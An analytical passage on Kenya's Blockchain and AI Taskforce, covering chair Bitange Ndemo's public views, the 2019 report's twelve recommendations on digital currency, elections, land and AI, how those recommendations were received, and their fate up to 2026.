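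Ndemo wrote a column about AI for the Nation, *Artificial Intelligence can solve many of Africa's challenges* (2018), after speaking at an AI conference in Cape Town. Even there, he discussed blockchain for several paragraphs, describing it as the latest wave and as a technology that works jointly with AI. He asked governments to invest in skills, protect citizens' data and build a legal framework. He said only that AI had some risks, "as in any venture", and that there was more to gain.

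His main example was facial recognition, which he said could search for one person among a million views, with an "obvious" benefit for security. He should have discussed the risk of false matches, because a system that wrongly matched one face in a thousand would flag about a thousand innocent people in a search of that size.

Ndemo was consistently optimistic about jobs. The column cited a British report by the accounting firm PwC to reassure readers that AI would create as many jobs as it destroyed. Britain was a poor guide to Kenya, where 83% of workers were in the informal sector, according to the BBC. In May 2019 Ndemo argued that people who feared for jobs had overlooked what Kenya News Agency printed as the "geek economy", probably the gig economy of short online tasks. He also said that Microsoft would hire more than 600 software engineers in Nairobi. About a million young Kenyans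 were joining the workforce every year. Online tasks could provide work for more of them than Microsoft would, but the pay could be modest. Lucy earned $7 on a productive day.

Mucheru was franker, admitting to the BBC that AI would eliminate some jobs. Ndemo wrote in his Business Daily column of 30 August 2019, a month after the taskforce reported, that technology "disrupts and shifts jobs around rather than eliminates them" (Ndemo (2019), in *Technology-related economic opportunities far outweighs job losses, argues columnist*). He argued, fairly, that Kenya used too little technology for it to explain that year's layoffs, but this was weak evidence of what would happen as use grew. In August 2026 Kenya's technology envoy, Phillip Thigo, still expected a net gain, with 170 million jobs created worldwide by 2030 and 92 million lost. But he also said that "jobs will be lost", as allAfrica's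 *AI Will Take Some Jobs* (2026) reported.

Ndemo's other remarks on AI were brief. At a Nairobi meet-up in May 2019, he said technology could create trust but AI could not create empathy. In July, he said AI could improve education through personalised lessons. M-Shule, a Kenyan company that Ochieng had praised in March, was already texting pupils lessons that adapted to their skills.

Ndemo was least consistent about the risk to privacy. He had asked governments to protect personal data, yet in May 2019 he recommended biometric technology against cybercrime and endorsed the biometric registration then under way in Kenya. Theft of biometric data is hard to remedy because a person cannot change a fingerprint as they would a password. Kenya did not pass a data protection law until late 2019, after the taskforce had delivered its report.

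## The 2019 report, its delay and what followed, November 2018 to December 2026

Some of the taskforce's advice reached the press within two months of its original deadline. On 17 July 2018, TechMoran's *Kenya’s Blockchain Taskforce recommending the creation of a local cryptocurrency* reported that the taskforce wanted a state digital currency and a trusted identity for every citizen. Citizen Digital's *Blockchain taskforce mulls regulated digital currency* described the same currency, based on an abridged version of the report. The full report had 192 pages in November, according to Kondo. Onyango said that month that the members were waiting for an appointment with Mucheru, which came eight months later.

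On 1 April 2019 Ali Hussein, a technology consultant, posted a message headed "Reminder No. 1" to the KICTANet mailing list. Hussein (2019), in *Blockchain Taskforce Report*, asked whether the report should already have come out, "almost 9 months later", and appealed to Ndemo by name for an update. Mwendwa Kivuva replied with a list of six government documents that subscribers were waiting for, including a draft ICT policy from 2016 and the data protection bill. The thread contains no reply from Ndemo or the ministry. The discussion moved on to a recent meeting between the ministry and the Kenya Private Sector Alliance, a business association, to which KICTANet had not been invited. Hussein warned against confusing the alliance "with the Kenyan People".

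Ndemo handed the report to Mucheru on 25 July 2019, almost seventeen months after the taskforce was appointed. "I have been sued for not releasing the report," the minister said, according to Nation's *Blockchain technology can help Kenya win graft war*. It is unclear who sued him, and the accounts of the handover give no reason for the delay.

Revision may explain part of the delay. The published version had 123 pages, 69 fewer than Onyango's. In a passage quoted by Business Daily's *Charting the way forward in Kenya's Blockchain adoption*, the taskforce wrote that Sierra Leone's 2018 presidential election took place "last year", so somebody was still working on the text in 2019. But the members had been ready to hand over a version in November 2018, and Mucheru could have received it then.

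### The twelve recommendations

The taskforce made twelve recommendations in its report, *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya: Exploration and Analysis*. BitKE, a Kenyan cryptocurrency news site, listed their subjects as corruption, public debt, elections, payments, public services, a state digital currency, housing, medicines, manufacturing, cybersecurity, land and cross-border trade. Nearly all involved blockchain or digital tokens, and none was specifically about AI.

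The taskforce's main justification was that blockchain and AI offered a real means of fighting corruption because of their "transparency and immutability". That describes a blockchain fairly well, but AI systems are not inherently transparent or immutable. The foreign examples were also weaker than they sounded. Business Daily reported that Spain, Ghana, Georgia and Ukraine had had tremendous success, while Nation reported only that the last three were looking to reform their land registries.

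The recommendations on money were the most ambitious:

- **A national payment gateway.** Banks, cash machines and mobile money services would connect through one central point, which a public-private partnership would run. Ndemo said this would cut the cost of transactions and begin a move away from cash, Korir reported. The taskforce's model was India.
- **A state digital currency.** It would have a fixed face value and be legal tender for all public and private transactions.
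- **An infrastructure coin.** The government would sell digital tokens to Kenyans to pay for public works, as part of a wider framework for initial coin offerings.

The gateway did not need a blockchain, since its benefit would come from letting customers of different services pay each other. The gateway would also have made it easier for customers to leave M-Pesa for a competitor, and a state currency might have competed with M-Pesa directly. Safaricom had an executive and a director on the taskforce, but these two proposals do not look like favours to the company.

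Accounts of the digital currency differ on who would use it. Citizen Digital described it as universally accessible, like cash. Walubengo, writing after the handover, described a system in which the central bank would exchange tokens with retail banks, and an ordinary shopkeeper might never notice the change. TechMoran reported that the currency would enter the market through an initial coin offering. That is an odd way to introduce money with a fixed value, because investors usually buy tokens in these offerings hoping the price will rise.

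The infrastructure coin was supposed to reduce foreign debt. Ogundeji (2019), in *Kenya mulls over ICOs for citizens*, quoted the taskforce's advice to "issue an infrastructure coin or one that deals with the problem of unemployment". If the government sold coins to build a road and promised to buy them back, it would owe the money to Kenyans instead of foreign lenders, as it would with an ordinary domestic bond. If the coins paid a share of the tolls, the government would have sold part of its future income. If they did neither, buyers would depend on finding somebody else to buy them. The precedents mentioned in Business Today's *How blockchain technology can help reduce fraud in Kenya* were also poor. Venezuela launched an oil-backed coin during hyperinflation and US sanctions, and Estonia had not yet issued a coin.

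Other proposals were more modest. The taskforce wanted Kenya to automate all its land records before anything else, and to amend two land laws to allow electronic titles. Starting with the records was sensible given the state of the paper registries. To reduce fraud, farmers would receive fertiliser subsidies as tokens tied to their identity. South Africa Today's *Kenyan taskforce calls for state to regulate AI and blockchain* also lists a "digital locker" for each citizen's official documents and a health token to reward people for living healthily.

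The taskforce recommended a regulatory sandbox as the first step, and a "brain trust", a standing group of experts. ITWeb Africa wrote that the group would manage all the emerging technologies, while *Old Cracks New Tech* describes it as helping the ministry anticipate and prepare for developments in AI. The second role is more realistic for a small advisory group.

### Ndemo's case for blockchain in elections

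At the handover Ndemo said that using blockchain and AI in general elections would improve trust in the vote and eliminate disputes between competing political groups. He said the parties would see results as they streamed in to the electoral commission, so they would already know the winner before it was announced. Mucheru was excited by the possibility of an electronic election in 2022, with a winner known by midnight.

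A shared ledger could help protect election results between the polling station and the announcement. If officials at one station report 300 votes for one candidate and 200 for another, and the commission, the parties and independent observers all hold copies of those figures, nobody can reverse them unnoticed at the national tally. Each party can also add up the totals for itself.

But, as with land titles, the ledger would preserve a false first entry. If the officials reversed the two figures before sending them, every copy would hold the same wrong result. The best check on that is a party agent who watched the count and has a signed copy of the result form. A ledger also cannot show whether the person who cast a ballot was the registered voter. Ndemo's answer to that problem was the Huduma Namba, a national identity number linked to biometric data. It might stop one person from voting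 under another's name, but it would not stop officials from adding ballots to a box.

Fully electronic voting would be harder still, because the system would have to recognise each voter to prevent double voting, yet keep the voter's choice secret from everyone, including the officials who run it. Cryptographers have designed methods for this, but faulty or hacked software on a voting machine could change a vote before the ledger recorded it. Mucheru argued that people who trust M-Pesa should be able to trust technology in elections. M-Pesa customers can check their balance after each payment and complain if it is wrong, but a secret ballot makes that kind of checking much harder.

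The taskforce was more cautious than Mucheru. It proposed starting with county assembly elections and moving to the presidential tally only after building confidence. Its precedent was Sierra Leone, where, by the taskforce's own account, the blockchain tally was a demonstration run alongside the normal process. A similar trial in Kenya would have been cheap and fairly safe, but it would not have solved the more basic problem of getting results from polling stations to the ledger. In the 2017 election, the mobile networks that the system relied on were unavailable and there was no alternative, according to the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola in *Old Cracks New Tech*.

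In the 2022 presidential election, Kenya tried the most useful part of Ndemo's idea without a blockchain. The electoral commission put images of the polling stations' result forms on a public website, where anyone could add up the votes. The losing candidate, Raila Odinga, still challenged the result in the Supreme Court, which upheld it.

### The report's advice on AI

Nyabola concluded from the balance of the report that the government saw far more use for distributed ledgers than for AI. The taskforce expected AI to help analyse data, make decisions efficiently and predict events in each of the Big Four areas. The uses it described were plausible, and most needed neither a blockchain nor a token. In health, AI might help sort patients by urgency more quickly and bring specialists closer to them. In farming, it might predict droughts and pest attacks from weather data. Manufacturers could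 predict machine failures, and tenants, landlords and buyers could get better search tools and property valuations.

The two practical examples, both from Kenyan start-ups, were M-Shule's adaptive lessons and Twiga Foods' project with IBM to create credit profiles for small traders with no credit history, many of them women selling vegetables. Kenya Yearbook's *Kenyan start-ups Twiga Foods and M-Shule leverage AI and Blockchain* says that hundreds of small businesses could get loans without collateral as a result. Two taskforce members worked at IBM's Nairobi laboratory, so the taskforce was showcasing their employer's project. Twiga was a reasonable choice in a country with few examples, but Nyabola found that its use of AI was at an early stage and that there was little public information about it.

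The taskforce warned that Kenya had little local data for training AI systems, and that many systems learned from data about countries quite unlike Kenya. A credit model trained on people with salaries and bank accounts, for instance, could wrongly reject a trader who is paid in cash. The taskforce recommended local research in response, and it listed biased systems and bad training data among the risks of AI. It also called for investment in skills and for wide public education, so that citizens would understand the technologies and their implications.

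The report was much gloomier about jobs than Ndemo, the taskforce's chair. It raised the possibility of mass unemployment from automation, particularly in the civil service. Even if Ndemo was right that technology mostly shifts jobs around, a clerk who loses a government post might not be able to take up the new work. This risk was not prominent in the public discussion, though it should have been, because Mucheru had promoted the technologies partly as a way to create jobs.

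The taskforce wanted permissive regulation, with a sandbox that would suspend laws standing in the way of some AI activities, but it also wanted protection from the risks of AI. Akello (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Kenya*, a policy brief for the digital rights organisation Paradigm Initiative, reports that the taskforce blamed a lack of regulation for risks to privacy, the use of AI as a weapon and the replacement of human workers. It recommended policies that would promote AI while protecting human rights, and an analysis of the risks with measures to reduce them. The two aims are compatible if a sandbox has strict limits, but suspending a law is risky if that law protects the people in the trial.

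Nyabola's main criticism was about privacy. The taskforce named state surveillance as a danger, yet it proposed that the government be the main collector of data and treated profit as a desirable result of using AI. She thought major privacy concerns had not affected its plans for deployment. Her criticism seems fair. The report included several risks that were missing from the 2018 launch, but it mostly listed them as challenges alongside a programme that would make some of them worse.

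### How people received it

The technology site Techweez was sceptical of the whole field. It said enthusiasts thought blockchain could solve everything from unfair elections to the national debt, two problems the taskforce had applied it to. But it found some of the proposed uses compelling, and said they were "mere recommendations" that needed more scrutiny. It also quoted Mucheru as saying that the recommendations "have come from the industry".

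Nation's *Kenya blockchain report a welcome move* was far warmer. Walubengo, who wrote the column, had helped to write the report as a member of the taskforce, but the note under the column identified him only as a university lecturer. He repeated his case for sharing control of government records, and urged Kenyans to read the report and build local solutions. His case was serious, but the newspaper should have told readers of his role.

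Outside businesses mostly wanted the government to go further or to share more information. Suyash Sumaroo, whose company in Mauritius was working on regulated token sales, told Ogundeji that a framework would benefit Kenya but that the government should also have set precise technical requirements. Peter Dole, whose Kenyan company ran a land listing on a blockchain, complained about transparency and asked for "disclosures of interests in whatever is recommended". His request was reasonable, since South Africa Today reported that the taskforce members' employers included Safaricom, IBM, Cisco and the African Development Bank.

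In August 2019 Roselyn Gicira, chair of the Blockchain Association of Kenya, led a meeting in Nairobi to critique the report. Nation's *Go for blockchain and AI, forum urges Kenyan firms* reported that the participants found more opportunities than challenges and proposed further uses in shipping and stock control. The association was not really an outside reviewer, since BitKE had named it among the key players and contributors in the report and the wider field.

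### What became of the recommendations

Mucheru promised at the handover to release the report for public comment and then take it to parliament for discussion. The ministry posted it online, but there is no sign that a formal consultation or a parliamentary debate followed. The August meeting was the association's own event.

| Recommendation | Position in December 2026 | Connection with the taskforce |
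|---|---|---|
| Single digital identity | Adopted in another form | The government had started before the handover |
| Regulatory sandbox | Adopted in another form, by separate regulators | One sandbox predates the report; no known credit for the other |
| Framework for digital assets | Adopted in another form, through a 2025 law | Sequence only |
| State digital currency | Not adopted | The central bank studied the idea itself |
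| Infrastructure coin | No sign of adoption | None known |
| National payment gateway | Unknown | None known |
| Blockchain for counting votes | Not used for the 2022 presidential result | None known |
| Standing "brain trust" | Unknown | None known |
| AI policy that protects rights | Partly adopted: a strategy exists, but a policy and a law are unfinished | Sequence only, on present evidence |

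In 2021 Nyabola judged that the government had begun to carry out only one recommendation, the identity database. The taskforce deserves little credit for that, because the government announced the Huduma Namba registration in February 2019, five months before the handover and after decades of attempts to reform the identity system. The taskforce had suggested a trusted identity in 2018, so it may have added some support to an existing plan.

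The Huduma Namba also did more than the taskforce to produce Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019. Members of minority groups sued over the registration, fearing that it would preserve the discrimination in the old system. Nyabola writes that the case forced the government to suspend the scheme and hastily pass the law. A data protection bill was already on Kivuva's list in April 2019, so the idea did not originate in the taskforce's report either. The Act then limited the identity project. In *Republic v Joe Mucheru* (2021), the High Court quashed the decision to issue Huduma cards and ordered the government to assess the risks to personal data first. The government's plan for 2022–2032 still includes a unified digital identity, along with the use of AI and blockchain in public services, according to Digital Watch's *The Kenya National Digital Master Plan 2022-2032*.

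The Capital Markets Authority's sandbox, which Ndemo praised in May 2019, predates the report. The Communications Authority also has a sandbox. *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya*, a page in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, lists that sandbox separately from the taskforce's work.

The central bank consulted the public on the digital currency in 2022 and remained unconvinced. In June that year its governor, Njoroge, insisted on starting from the problem a currency would solve. Human Rights Foundation's *Kenya CBDC Tracker* reports that he noted a rise in financial inclusion from 26.7% in 2006 to 83.7% in 2021, which he credited largely to private services such as M-Pesa. This was a good answer to the taskforce's argument about financial inclusion, since most Kenyans could already pay each other by phone. In 2023 the bank said a digital currency was not a compelling priority in the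 short to medium term.

Kenya did regulate private digital assets, through the Virtual Asset Service Providers Act of 2025, which made the central bank and the Capital Markets Authority responsible for licensing companies that deal in them. Ndemo had long wanted a legal framework, but the Act came six years after the report, and other countries were writing similar laws in the meantime. There is no sign that the Act's drafters relied on the taskforce.

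Ndemo stayed confident in blockchain after the handover. In February 2020 he told Nation that it would meet "some hurdles" but that every sector would eventually adopt it. He does not seem to have commented publicly on what the government did with his report. *Come up with concrete measures to harness emerging technologies*, an opinion article published in The Standard in 2022 or later, called for action and still cited the 2019 report as one of the few African plans of its kind.

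AI policy took longer and no longer depended on blockchain when it came. Akello wrote in January 2022 that the government had yet to make laws or policies for AI, despite the taskforce's advice. Consultation on a national strategy began only in April 2024, and the government launched the strategy in March 2025. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) has chapters on data, talent, research, governance and ethics, which overlap with the taskforce's concerns. Press Portal's *Kenya Launches National Strategy For Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the laws and plans that the strategy refers to, including the Data Protection Act and the digital master plan. The list does not include the taskforce's report, although it may be incomplete. The overlap alone is weak evidence of influence, because almost any national AI strategy would cover those subjects.

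According to EY (2025), the strategy provides for light regulation first and legislation as the use of AI matures. This resembles the taskforce's preference for experiments before full rules. TechAfrica News (2025) reported that officials started work on a separate National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy in November 2025. In September 2026, Kimaiyo (2026) still described the country as moving towards a policy.

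The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, would go well beyond what the taskforce is known to have proposed. The taskforce asked in 2019 for an analysis of AI's risks, while the bill would create an AI Commissioner to assess them, investigate and act on people's complaints about biased algorithms, and keep a public register of high-risk systems. Talk Africa, which gives the bill's year as 2024, reported that it was before the Senate.
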